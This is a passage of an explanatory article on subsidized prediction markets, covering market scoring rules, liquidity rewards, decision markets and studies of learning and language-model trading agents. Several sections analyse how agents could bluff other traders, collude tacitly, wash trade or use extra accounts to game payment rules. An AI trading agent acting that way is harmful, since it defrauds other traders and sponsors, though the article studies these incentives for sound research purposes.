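# What AI trading agents learn to do in subsidized prediction markets

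## Prediction markets, their subsidies and the agents that trade in them

A prediction market trades contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, so anyone can read the price as a probability. The Iowa Electronic Markets have listed such contracts on US elections since 1988. The largest venues now are Kalshi, which the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) designated as an exchange in 2020, and Polymarket, which settles its trades on a blockchain. Many people trade there to bet, but some markets exist because somebody wants the forecast. Hewlett-Packard ran one among its employees in the 1990s to predict printer sales, and it beat the company's experts six times out of eight. Often hardly anyone will trade on the question a sponsor wants forecast, so the sponsor has to spend money to attract traders. This money is the subsidy, and software agents are now among the traders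 who can collect it.

### From a price to a probability

A prediction market might offer a contract that pays $1 if a certain bridge opens by June and nothing otherwise. A trader who puts the chance at 70% values the contract at 70 cents, so she expects to gain by buying below that price or selling above it. Other traders do the same with their own estimates, and the price settles where buying and selling balance. In the Stanford lecture notes *Prediction Markets*, Roughgarden (2016) therefore treats a price of 80 cents as a consensus forecast of 80%. This interpretation is only approximate. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which covers 353 million trades, finds that prices in political markets are persistently too close to 50%, while prices in short-horizon weather markets are too far from it.

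None of this works unless the trader finds someone to trade with. Most exchanges keep an order book, a list of offers to buy or sell that wait at a stated price until somebody accepts them. A market maker is a participant or program that stands ready to do both. It might bid 48 cents for the bridge contract and ask 52, and it earns the 4-cent spread whenever a buyer and a seller arrive in turn. (Kalshi's *Makers and Takers* uses the term more loosely, for anyone with a waiting, or "resting", order.)

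A market maker is exposed to adverse selection because better-informed traders choose when to trade with it. Suppose the maker thinks the bridge has an even chance of opening in time. One trader in ten is an engineer on the project who knows the answer, and the other nine are noise traders, whose orders carry no information about the outcome because they buy or sell at random. So 55% of traders buy if the bridge will open in time, and 45% buy if it won't. An order to buy raises the estimated chance of opening to 55%, so the maker has to ask 55 cents, and likewise bid 45, to break even. If half the traders are engineers, it has to ask 75 and bid 25. Few noise traders will accept such prices, and as they leave, the share of engineers rises and the spread between the two prices has to widen again. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, traces this account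 of the spread to a 1985 model by Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom.

The risk of trading against someone better informed is greatest on obscure questions. Hardly anyone bets on a bridge for fun, so whoever trades probably knows something, and nobody quotes prices because there are too few other customers to make up the loss. In Roughgarden's extreme case, a single trader has excellent information, but the order book still produces no price because there is no one to trade with. Something similar may be happening on Polymarket's military questions, where the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) identified 152 suspicious accounts among those making longshot bets. If the suspicion is right, the people quoting prices in those markets were losing money to insiders.

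### Two kinds of subsidy

A sponsor can replace the missing market maker with a program and cover the program's losses. This automated market maker always quotes a price, raising it as people buy and lowering it as they sell, so even a lone trader can move the price to her own estimate. The best-known design is the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in the early 2000s. Its sponsor can fix the largest possible loss in advance, however many people trade. Aldridge calls the parameter that sets this limit "a designed subsidy", because a larger value makes the market deeper but raises the sponsor's maximum loss. The sponsor loses money to the extent that the final price is a better forecast than the opening one, and so is in effect paying for information.

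The alternative is to keep the order book and pay other people to post orders on it. Kalshi's *Liquidity Incentive Program* pays a liquidity reward, which is a payment for resting orders whether or not they trade. Kalshi takes a snapshot of the order book once a second, scores each qualifying order by its size and its closeness to a reference price near the best bid, and divides a pool of $1 to $1,000 per market per day according to the scores. A snapshot counts only if both sides of the book reach a target depth. In Kalshi's example, a trader with 20% of the total score in a $100 pool receives $16, because the book was deep enough in only 8,000 of 10,000 snapshots. Gemini's *Liquidity Rewards Program* (2026) also pays for orders that never execute. Kalshi's *Liquidity Provider Program* describes auctions in which firms name the lowest payment they would accept from Kalshi to quote a group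 of markets. Kalshi's list for June 2026 had nine such groups, six with one paid provider and three with two.

The formula for a liquidity reward does not include the event's outcome. The outcome affects the market maker only through trading losses, which the maker still bears, so an agent has a reason to look for orders that score well but seldom trade. *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that makers on an order book can also cancel their quotes when news arrives, whereas an automated maker has to keep trading at the price its formula gives. The order-book depth that a sponsor has paid for may therefore vanish just when an informed trader appears. Polymarket nevertheless moved from an automated maker to an order book. Aldridge's explanation is that an automated maker is worth its cost only while counterparties are scarce.

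### What a rule rewards and what an agent learns

Behind the LMSR lies an older device for paying a single forecaster. A strictly proper scoring rule is a payment for a forecast whose expected value is highest only when the forecaster reports their true probability. Suppose the forecaster believes that the bridge has a 70% chance. One sponsor pays $1 minus the squared error of the report, counting an opening as 1 and a failure to open as 0. Another pays, in dollars, whatever probability the forecaster gave to the thing that happened. The forecaster can expect these payments:

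| Reported probability | $1 minus squared error | Probability given to the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.75 | $0.50 |
| 70% (honest) | $0.79 | $0.58 |
| 90% | $0.75 | $0.66 |
| 100% | $0.70 | $0.70 |

The squared-error rule is strictly proper. The other rule looks just as reasonable but rewards a forecaster for claiming certainty. A market scoring rule such as the LMSR turns a proper rule into a market by paying each trader for improving on the previous forecast. Roughgarden's proof that honesty is then optimal covers traders who trade only once and myopic traders, who care only about the profit from the current trade.

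The table describes an incentive, which is a property of the payment rule and can be worked out before anybody trades. A policy is an agent's way of choosing an action in each situation, and a learning agent acquires its policy by training on the rule. The policy it learns may not match the incentive. An agent that explored too little may miss the most profitable action, and several agents learning side by side may settle into a pattern that could not have been predicted from the rule alone. US regulators have so far concentrated on the incentive. According to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets* (2026), the CFTC expects exchanges to map each reward to the trading behavior it may encourage, including wash trading (trading with oneself or with partners to create volume without taking real risk). An exchange can do this without training an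 agent, but has to train one to find out which of those behaviors it will actually learn.

Researchers have mostly used three kinds of agent. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, is the simplest. The agent keeps a table with an estimated value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in each situation *s*. After taking an action it receives a profit *π*, finds itself in a new situation *s′*, and revises one entry:

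*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − *α*) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* [*π* + *δ* max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)]

Here *α* is the learning rate, *δ* is the weight on future profit, and the maximum runs over the actions *a′* available next. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but occasionally tries one at random. A lone agent in a stable environment learns the best policy if it explores enough. This is no longer guaranteed with several learners, because each is part of the others' environment and keeps changing.

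Policy-gradient training replaces the table with a policy, a function that gives each action a probability. The function has adjustable parameters and is usually a neural network. After the agent acts and collects its profit, training shifts the parameters so that actions with better-than-usual results become more probable and the rest less so. The size of the shift depends on how far the profit was above or below a baseline. Because a network can process situations it wasn't trained on, including ones described in words, this method also suits language models.

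A prompted language-model agent may never have trained on a market. Its developer writes instructions, supplies prices and current holdings, perhaps adds a web search, and passes the model's answer to the exchange as an order. The model can keep notes and read about its past losses, so its trading may change from week to week, but its parameters do not change. Its habits come from earlier training and the prompt. If such an agent games a subsidy, its behavior is mainly evidence about that training and prompt, and much weaker evidence about what agents learn from the subsidy.

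### An experiment with two sellers

Judging what several agents in the same market have learned requires benchmarks. The Nash benchmark is the outcome in which no participant can gain by changing only its own action, when each round is treated as a separate game. The cartel benchmark is the outcome that maximizes the participants' joint profit. Two market makers at the cartel benchmark would both quote wide spreads, even though each could win the other's customers by narrowing its own.

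Profits between the benchmarks may come from tacit collusion, in which the expected punishment of deviators restrains competition without agreement or communication. They may also come from agents that have failed to find the better price. The difference is enforcement, a response by rivals that makes deviating from the collusive outcome unprofitable. Some authors, however, use "collusion" for high profits alone.

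*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiment that made the distinction standard. Two simulated firms sold similar products, and a separate Q-learning program set each firm's price. In every period, each program chose one of 15 prices, from a little below the Nash price to a little above the monopoly price. It based the choice on both firms' prices in the previous period. That gave 225 possible situations and a table of 3,375 entries, one for each price in each situation. The programs could not communicate and started with no information about demand. They experimented less often over time, and a session ended once the price each program rated highest in each situation had not changed for 100,000 periods. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions.

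The economists measured the programs' profit above the Nash benchmark as a share of the gap between the Nash and cartel benchmarks, so 0% means full competition and 100% means a perfect cartel. The programs reached between 70% and 90% over a wide range of learning rates and exploration speeds, and about 85% in the main case. The share was 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

High profits alone would not have proved collusion, so after the programs had finished learning, Calvano and colleagues forced one to cut its price for a single period and then let both continue as they had learned. The rival cut its price in the next period, and both prices returned to their old level, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the cut was unprofitable for the firm that made it. Small cuts give the clearest evidence, because both programs then went below the forced price before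 recovering, which a system drifting back to its resting point would not do.

They also removed the conditions for punishment. Programs without memory cannot respond to a rival's last price, and their profits stayed close to the competitive level. When the programs put a weight of only 0.35 on the next period's profit, the gain fell to 16%, and the coarse grid of prices could account for perhaps 12 points of that. The payment rule stayed the same, with each firm keeping its own profit. Changes in the learners' memory and in the weight they put on future profit were enough to move them from near-cartel prices to near-competitive ones.

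This is a proof of concept in a highly simplified market. Learning took at least hundreds of thousands of periods, demand followed a fixed formula in the main case, and no customer knew more than the sellers. A market maker on the bridge contract faces the better-informed engineer as well as its rivals, so a wide spread there may only be protection against losses to the engineer.

### Agents on event markets in 2026

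AI agents already trade on these venues with real money. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six prompted language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days from January 12. All six lost between 16% and 31%. Most of their settled bets were on the weather, so the result largely reflects how well last winter's models forecast temperatures. On Polymarket, where they could choose their own markets, the same models lost about 1% on average over a month. The software let them accept existing orders but not leave their own orders open, so none could have earned a liquidity reward.

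Retail investors can also use AI agents to trade in prediction markets. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*, reported in September that customers of the investing app Public can describe a strategy to an AI agent, which turns it into rules that run as fixed code once the customer approves them. The AI writes the policy but does not learn from the trades. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), which describes a language-model agent with a live Polymarket account, says large-scale policy training on live markets is infeasible because every exploratory trade spends real money. This is one reason such training is rare, and for now evidence on what agents learn from a payment rule has to come mostly from simulations.

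Prediction markets are large in total, but most are thinly traded. Kalshi handled about $142 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including $68 billion involving parlays, which are bets that combine several outcomes, according to *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026). Sports trading drove most of the growth over the summer, according to *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026). In thinly traded markets, an order can easily fail. In *Prediction Arena*, the exchanges frequently rejected the models' orders because nobody was offering contracts at the requested price, and spreads of 2 to 5 cents were common.

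*The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) measured how many makers supply liquidity in a sample of 600 Polymarket markets, mostly on crypto and sports. The median market had the equivalent of about 32 makers of equal size, but one to three accounts dominated some thin or niche markets. Professional firms could supply more liquidity, but only a few have tried, including Jump Trading and Susquehanna. Baird-Remba (2026), in *Will Kalshi and Polymarket win over prop shops?*, found that most of the others were holding off because of patchy liquidity and legal doubts.

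## The logarithmic market scoring rule when traders return

Roughgarden's proof that honesty is optimal does not cover traders who return and care about their later profits. A software agent can trade as often as its account allows, and a learning agent may value later profits almost as much as the present one. Each trade makes or loses money, but it also changes what the other traders believe, which changes the prices at which the agent will trade next. Whether the agent should still move the price to its own estimate depends on what the others know and how they react.

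### Prices, losses and the honest single trade

The LMSR sells shares in each of *n* possible outcomes, and a share pays $1 if its outcome happens. If traders hold *q*₁ shares in outcome 1, *q*₂ in outcome 2 and so on, the program computes a cost function:

*C*(*q*) = *b* ln[exp(*q*₁/*b*) + … + exp(*q*ₙ/*b*)]

A trader whose order changes the total holdings from *q* to *q′* pays *C*(*q′*) − *C*(*q*). The price of outcome *i* is the rate at which the cost rises as the trader buys more of it:

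*p*ᵢ = exp(*q*ᵢ/*b*) / [exp(*q*₁/*b*) + … + exp(*q*ₙ/*b*)]

The prices always add up to $1. The sponsor sets the market's depth through *b*.

The limit on the sponsor's loss follows from the cost function. Before anyone trades, every price is 1/*n* and *C* equals *b* ln *n*, so by the time the market closes the program has collected *C*(*q*) − *b* ln *n*. If outcome *i* wins, the program must pay *q*ᵢ dollars to the holders of its shares. Since *C*(*q*) is at least as large as every *q*ᵢ, the sponsor cannot lose more than *b* ln *n*. With two outcomes and *b* = 100, that is $69.31. A sponsor who opens the market at uneven prices risks more. If the opening price is 10 cents and the event happens, the loss can reach 100 ln 10, or about $230.

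Taking logarithms in the price formula gives *b* ln *p*ᵢ = *q*ᵢ − *C*(*q*). A trade therefore changes *b* ln *p*ᵢ by the number of shares in outcome *i* that the trader gains, minus the money she pays. This change is her profit if outcome *i* happens, and it equals *b* ln(*p′*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the price before her trade and *p′*ᵢ the price after it. As *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) points out, each trader in effect pays the previous trader's score, so the intermediate payments cancel and the sponsor's net payment depends only on the opening and final prices.

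Suppose a trader believes that the bridge will open with probability *β*, finds the price at *p*₀ and moves it to *p*. Her expected profit is

*b* [*β* ln(*p*/*p*₀) + (1 − *β*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*₀))]

The slope of this expression in *p* is *b*[*β*/*p* − (1 − *β*)/(1 − *p*)], which is positive when *p* is below *β* and negative when *p* is above it, so she should stop at *p* = *β*. The price she found affects how much she earns but not where she should stop. Other strictly proper rules share this property. In their tutorial *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets*, Wang and Yu (2026) derive it from convexity. The expected score of an honest report is a convex function of the belief, and the expected score of a false report lies on one of that function's tangent lines, below the curve.

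With *b* = 100, a price of 50 cents and a belief of 80%, the trader buys 138.6 shares for $91.63, which moves the price to 80 cents. She makes $47.00 if the bridge opens and loses the $91.63 if it does not, so by her own estimate her expected profit is $19.27. It would be $16.70 if she stopped at 70 cents and $14.83 if she went on to 90 cents. If nobody trades after her and the bridge opens, the sponsor loses $47.00. The sponsor would lose the full $69.31 only if traders pushed the price all the way to $1 and were right.

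She needs the full $91.63 to move the price all the way to her belief. With $50 she would get it to about 70 cents. Fortnow and Sami (2012), in *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules*, show that a trader with too little money still moves the price of a two-outcome contract toward her belief, as far as her budget lasts. They also prove that with three or more outcomes, no smooth scoring rule always makes it optimal for such a trader to move the prices straight toward her belief. Traders with different beliefs may then make the same trade, so later traders cannot tell which belief was behind it.

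### A bluff and its victim

*Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (2020) calls the property just derived "one-step" truthfulness. The property doesn't cover a trader who gets another turn and might therefore wait or deliberately mislead. *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets* (Ghoneim and Williamson, 2012) works through an example of both. A software company runs an LMSR with *b* = 1 on whether it will release a program in March or June, and opens the price of March at 0.50. One trader puts the chance of March at 40%. A programmer at the company puts it at 70%, but he adjusts his estimate when he sees the market, adding 10 percentage points if the price favors March and subtracting 10 if it favors June.

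Suppose that the trader can act both before and after the programmer. By her own estimate, she can expect these profits:

| Her first trade | Profit on it | Price the programmer leaves | Profit from returning it to 0.40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, to 0.40 | 0.0201 | 0.60 | 0.0811 | 0.1012 |
| None | 0 | 0.70 | 0.1920 | 0.1920 |
| Misleading, to 0.51 | −0.0042 | 0.80 | 0.3819 | 0.3777 |

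Ghoneim and Williamson calculate the results of waiting and bluffing, and the honest row follows from the same assumptions. Waiting nearly doubles her profit because the programmer's estimate is further from hers than the opening price was. Bluffing nearly doubles it again. With *b* = 100, every figure is a hundred times larger, so a false trade costing 42 cents sets up a correction worth $38.19.

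The result depends heavily on how the programmer responds to the price. He shifts by the full 10 points whether it is 0.51 or 0.99, and ignores who moved it and whether that person will return. The trader learns nothing from his trade and still believes in 40%. The example also does not assume that she knows how he adjusts. It proves that a bluff can pay against a trader like him, which refutes a general claim of honesty, but it does not show how often a trader would meet one.

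The trader's extra profit from this bluff comes from the programmer, not the sponsor, whose total payment is the same in all three rows because the final price is always 0.40. By her estimate, he loses about 0.36 on his trade when she bluffs. The bluff still harms the sponsor because the price is wrong in the meantime and people who lose money this way may stop trading.

Ghoneim and Williamson propose a rule that removes the temptation. Every trader gives a private estimate as well as a final one, and is paid only for her last report. That report is scored against other people's private estimates, which her trades cannot influence. Because the payments no longer cancel out, the sponsor's worst-case loss grows with the number of traders.

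### When early trading pays

A more careful trader than the programmer would ask whether the other trader had a reason to lie. Game theorists model this reasoning with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, every trader's plan is the best available at each stage, given the others' plans, and traders update their beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever they can. No trader is systematically fooled. Whether early trading is still honest then depends on how the traders' pieces of information are related.

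Let Alice trade first, Bob second and Alice again last, in a market with *b* = 100. In one version, each has an engineer's report on the bridge. A report is right 80% of the time, the two engineers err independently, and the market opens at 50 cents. In another version, the bridge will open only if the steel arrives and an inspection succeeds. Each has an even chance, independently of the other, so the market opens at 25 cents. Alice knows about the steel and Bob about the inspection. Before either learns anything, the two pieces of information have these average values to the people who trade on them:

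| Information | Revealed first | Revealed second |
|---|---|---|
| Two engineers' reports | $19.27 | $12.65 |
| Steel and inspection | $21.58 | $34.66 |

The reports are substitutes. Each is worth less once the other is in the price, so Alice should trade on hers at once. News of the steel and news of the inspection are complements, because each is worth more to somebody who knows the other. With complements, Alice does better to leave the price alone, let Bob reveal what he knows, and trade last. The sponsor expects to pay $56.23 for the steel and inspection news, whichever is revealed first. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) shows more generally that, for this order of trading under the logarithmic rule, revealing at once is an equilibrium for substitutes and waiting until the last turn is an equilibrium for complements.

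In the steel example, Alice won't trade honestly at the start if Bob would believe her, because a bluff would then be very profitable. Say she knows that the steel will not arrive, so the bridge cannot open. She buys from 25 up to 50 cents, as she would if the steel were coming, and loses $40.55 for certain on that trade. Half the time Bob knows that the inspection will succeed, concludes that the bridge will open, and buys up to perhaps 99 cents. Alice then makes about $460 by pushing the price back down to almost zero. On average she gains about $190, compared with $28.77 from honest trading at the start and $34.66 from waiting. If Bob works this out, he stops trusting her early trades and the gain disappears, so waiting is the better choice.

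In a 2010 article on gaming prediction markets, Yiling Chen, Hanson and several co-authors had found this dependence on the type of information. *The Structure of Signals* (2012) explains that, in their results, honest trading is an equilibrium when the outcome generates the traders' signals, as with the engineers' reports. It is not an equilibrium, and bluffing can be profitable, when the signals are independent of one another to begin with, as with the steel and the inspection.

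Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, extended the analysis to any number of traders and any fixed order of trading. They require that every different combination of signals implies a different probability, so that traders can read each other's information from the price. If the signals are strict substitutes in a strong sense, which also covers partial and noisy disclosure, everybody reveals their information as early as they can in every equilibrium. If the signals are complements in the same strong sense, everybody waits as long as possible in every perfect Bayesian equilibrium. The converses hold as well: where the signals are not strong substitutes, some order of trading rules out immediate honesty. (The steel example fails their requirement, because the bridge's chance is zero whether one condition fails or both, so for that case only the weaker result applies, that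 waiting is an equilibrium.)

Many real questions mix the two kinds of information, and for these the theorems guarantee neither a rush nor a full delay. A sponsor can't simply redesign the payments either. Chen and Waggoner looked for scoring rules that would turn a given set of signals into substitutes and got largely negative results. Their proofs do show that every trader is honest on her last turn, whatever the mix of information. She can no longer profit by misleading others, so the single-trade argument applies again.

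### Ostrovsky's theorem

If traders can wait or bluff, the sponsor needs to know whether the price eventually reflects what they know. Michael Ostrovsky proved in 2012 that it does under certain conditions, which *Designing Informative Securities* (Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan, 2012) restates and extends to several contracts at once. The proof assumes that traders take turns forever, are risk-neutral (they care only about average profit), and start from the same prior probabilities. It also assumes that everybody knows what kind of information each of the others has, but not its content. In every perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the price then converges to the value that the traders would give the contract if they pooled their information, provided that the contract is separable.

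A contract is separable if traders can never get stuck agreeing on a wrong price. More exactly, there must be no prior under which every trader, whatever she has learned, expects the same value for the contract while their pooled information implies a different one. If the price is wrong in a separable market, some trader always has a reason to move it. Ostrovsky's proof uses this to derive a contradiction. If the price settled at a wrong value, that trader could profit by departing from her plan, so the plan was not an equilibrium.

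Chen and colleagues describe a market that gets stuck. A political analyst in Washington knows whether winning the Iowa caucus will help or hurt a candidate in the general election, and so whether the two results will match. A caucus-goer knows whether the candidate will win Iowa. Together they know whether the candidate will win the general election, but each alone would give the candidate a 50% chance, whatever their information. The price therefore stays at 50 cents, and neither learns anything from the other. A second contract, on the caucus, would solve the problem, because the caucus-goer would trade it and the analyst could infer the caucus result from its price.

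The bridge contract does not have this problem. It pays in only one of the four combinations of steel and inspection, and *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2026) shows that a contract which pays one amount in a single state and another amount in all the rest is separable whatever the traders know. Few other contracts are separable in every case. Letting traders acquire information solves the problem for contracts that pay a different amount in every state, once information is cheap enough. A yes-or-no contract like the analyst's pays one amount in two states and a higher amount in the other two. For that type, the paper finds that the price can fail to reflect everything the traders know however cheap information becomes, as long as it is not free.

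The theorem does not guarantee speed. It holds even if Alice withholds her news until her last turn, which is little use to a sponsor who has to order materials before then. It also applies only to equilibria, and in 2012 it was still an open question whether prediction markets always have a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Learning agents might not reach one even where it exists.

Chen and colleagues also prove a version of this result for traders who care only about the current round and update their beliefs correctly. Separability is again necessary and sufficient for the price to reflect all of the traders' information, and it does so after finitely many rounds. How much traders value later profits therefore affects when their information reaches the price more than whether it does.

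### Coalitions and split identities

So far each trader has acted alone, but when a sponsor pays several forecasters separately, they can gain by coordinating their reports, even if none has information worth selling to the others. For example, suppose one forecaster believes an event has a 20% chance and another believes it has an 80% chance, and each is paid $1 minus the squared error of their report. If they report honestly, one receives $0.36 and the other $0.96, for a total of $1.32 whether or not the event happens. If both report 50%, each receives $0.75, for a total of $1.50. The sponsor then pays 18 cents more and doesn't learn what either forecaster believes.

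*Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (Chun and Shachter, 2012) proves that every strictly proper rule for a yes-or-no event has this weakness whenever the members of a coalition disagree. Under the quadratic rule, the gain grows with the square of the disagreement, so forecasters at 40% and 60% would share only 2 cents. The members need not know they belong to a coalition. A website could collect their forecasts, submit the average on behalf of each member, pay each what their own forecast would have earned, and keep the difference without knowing anything about the question.

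A sponsor who tries to infer forecasters' beliefs from their reports will often fail. In *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) give an example in which three forecasters believe the probability of an event is 40%, 50% and 90%. If all three report the same probability, anywhere from 54.6% to 63.7%, they are guaranteed a gain. The paper also constructs a payment rule under which each forecaster still does best individually by reporting honestly, but no group can guarantee itself a gain by colluding. The rule pays each forecaster for accuracy and deducts a multiple of the score earned by the others' average report, with a further adjustment. *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) points out that coalitions can still find false reports that raise every member's *expected* reward.

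The LMSR handles a coalition of all the traders better, because the payments between them cancel. Together they receive *b* ln(final price/opening price) if the event happens, and the corresponding amount if it does not. They can't increase that sum by agreeing on a false final price, so they want the last price to reflect everything they know. They also can't push the sponsor's loss above *b* ln *n*. But as long as they value later profits as much as immediate ones, they have no reason to hurry, and could leave the price at 50 cents for a month and correct it a minute before the close.

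A coalition of only some traders may still profit from hiding its disagreements. Suppose the forecasters at 20% and 80% trade in an LMSR with *b* = 100, and an outsider moves the price to 50 cents before each of them trades. If they trade honestly, each expects to make $19.27. But whichever way the event turns out, one loses $91.63 and the other makes $47.00, so together they are certain to lose $44.63 and would do better to stay out. Chun and Shachter prove the general result for cases where outsiders trade before every member and do not react to what the members do. They call these conditions "rather strong", and an outsider who learned from the coalition's trades would violate the second.

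One trader can form a coalition by opening several accounts. When a sponsor pays each forecaster separately, ten accounts that submit the same forecast collect ten payments. In the LMSR, however, the trader gains nothing by splitting a trade, because moving the price from 50 to 65 cents in one account and from 65 to 80 in another brings the same total profit as a single trade from 50 to 80. Wash trading also gains nothing, because a purchase and an immediate sale cancel exactly. Splitting a trade between accounts is never profitable under Fortnow and Sami's modified rule for traders with small budgets either.

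Extra accounts can still hide that a trader has come back. Bob distrusts Alice's first trade because he knows she has another turn. If the trade came from an unfamiliar account, he might mistake it for an honest trade by someone who won't return. A second account could also defeat Ghoneim and Williamson's remedy by submitting a false private estimate, which the rule would then compare with the first account's. The theorems on rushing and waiting assume that everybody knows who trades when, but nobody knows this on an anonymous exchange.

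### What learners should do, and the missing test

If no trader can affect the outcome, these results give fairly definite predictions for learning agents. An agent that puts no weight on later profits (*δ* = 0) should learn to move the price to its own estimate on every turn, whether the signals are substitutes or complements. To form that estimate, it must also learn what other agents' trades imply, so the estimate may be poor even when the agent trades honestly.

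An agent that values later profits should trade immediately in the version of the bridge market with engineers' reports. In the version with steel and inspection, it has to compare the $34.66 it can make on its next turn with what it can make now, $28.77 if it knows that the steel will not arrive and $14.38 if it knows that it will. If *δ* is above about 0.83, waiting is better with either piece of news. At 0.35, the low weight in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, trading at once is better with both.

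Bluffing is harder to predict because it depends on what the partner has learned. A patient learner that explores enough should discover the bluff if its partner is a fixed program, like the programmer in the software example. If the partner is also learning, the bluff may work only until the partner stops trusting early trades. The two might then settle on waiting or keep cycling between trust and deception, and no equilibrium theorem determines which.

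In the closest test so far, *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) told some language models in an LMSR market to maximize profit in the current round and others to maximize it over all rounds, and found no detectable effect on the accuracy of the final price. Ostrovsky's theorem predicts the same accuracy for both groups, so this result cannot show whether the models planned ahead. Galanis concludes from their messages that they did not. The models also followed a prompt and were not trained on their profits. Nobody appears to have trained LMSR traders that differ only in *δ* and compared them on substitutes and complements. Such an experiment would have to record the price after every trade, because the theory predicts that patient and impatient traders will differ mainly in how early their information reaches the price.

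## Questions whose outcome or decision the traders can influence

So far, nothing anybody did in the market has affected whether the bridge opened. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that John McCarthy explicitly assumed in 1956 that neither the forecaster nor the sponsor can influence the event. Many questions worth subsidizing violate this assumption. A sponsor may ask which of two contractors would finish on time because it is about to hire one of them, and the people who know most about a completion date are often doing the work that determines it.

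### Decision markets

Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999. For each action it might take, the sponsor opens a separate market to forecast what would happen if it took that action. When trading closes, the sponsor takes the action with the best forecast and settles that market on the outcome. It cancels the trades in the other markets, because nobody will find out what the other actions would have led to.

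Suppose that contractor A would finish the bridge on time with probability 0.8 and contractor B with probability 0.6. The market prices A correctly at 0.80 but B at only 0.30. One trader knows both true probabilities, and each market is an LMSR with *b* = 1. If she is honest, she leaves A alone and raises B to 0.60. The sponsor hires A and cancels her trade on B, so she earns nothing. If she also lowers A to 0.50, the sponsor hires B, and her expected profit is

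0.6 ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.7) ≈ 0.19

The trader loses no money by lying about A because the sponsor cancels that trade. The sponsor then hires a contractor who has a 60% chance of finishing on time instead of one who has an 80% chance.

This trick is safe only if she trades last, because another trader with the same information could move A's price back to 0.80 and get A hired after all. He would expect to make 0.19, and she would expect to lose the same amount. She could also get B hired by raising its price to 0.81, just above A's, but that lie would count toward her score, so her expected profit would be only 0.07. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the sponsor always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule makes honesty optimal for every trader, even when traders care only about the current trade.

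### Choosing at random

The remedy comes from Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*. The sponsor gives every action *a* some positive probability *d*ₐ, draws one at random, and divides each trader's score by the probability of the action drawn. If *E*ₐ is the profit a trader could expect from her trade on action *a* in an ordinary prediction market, her expected payment is now

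Σ *d*ₐ × (1/*d*ₐ) × *E*ₐ = Σ *E*ₐ

The probabilities cancel, so she gains nothing by changing them. The honest trader now expects 0.19 for correcting B, whichever contractor the sponsor is likely to hire. If she also lowers A to 0.50, she expects to lose 0.19 on A and is left with about zero. She doesn't need to know the probabilities, which depend on the final prices. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that only the last trader can know them, and that a trader's expected payoff is still the same as in a set of separate prediction markets. The results on waiting and early trading therefore also apply here.

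The cost depends on how rarely the sponsor is willing to hire B. The honest trader's expected payment is 0.19 in every row of this table:

| Probability of hiring B | Her payment if B is hired and finishes on time | If B is hired and is late | Standard deviation of her payment | Chance that the bridge is on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.39 | −1.12 | 0.89 | 70% |
| 10% | 6.93 | −5.60 | 2.02 | 78% |
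| 1% | 69.31 | −55.96 | 6.43 | 79.8% |

A sponsor that rarely takes the worse action has to make very large payments when it does, and the limit on its loss rises in the same proportion. With *b* = 100 and an opening price of 50 cents, hiring B with a probability of 1% raises the limit on the sponsor's loss in B's market from $69.31 to $6,931. Chen, Kash and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss has no limit if the probability of some action can fall toward zero.

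They also prove that payments cannot guarantee a strict incentive for honesty if any action has no chance of being chosen. Two traders who disagree only about that action would expect the same payment from any given report, so no payment rule can give each of them a strict reason to report her own belief. The sponsor must also keep its promise to take the worse action when the lottery selects it. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, doubts that people can commit themselves to sufficiently bad actions. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) avoids the lottery by scoring forecasts of something the sponsor can observe whichever action it takes, but this requires a suitable proxy.

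Dividing by the probability removes only the incentive to misreport that comes from the market itself. A trader who owns shares in contractor B still has a reason to understate A's prospects. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops separate scoring rules for experts with such a stake in the decision.

### Agents that learned from both rules

Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, trained agents on these payments. In a contextual bandit problem, a learner sees some information, acts once, collects a reward and starts afresh in the next round. In this one, a sponsor had to pick one of two urns and wanted a red one. Two-thirds of the balls in a red urn were red, compared with one-third in a blue urn. Every round began with new prior probabilities for both urns. Each agent in turn drew a ball, saw the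 previous report and replaced it with its own. The sponsor then picked the urn with the higher final probability of being red 90% of the time and the other urn 10% of the time. It paid each agent for the improvement in the logarithmic score, divided by the probability with which it had picked that urn.

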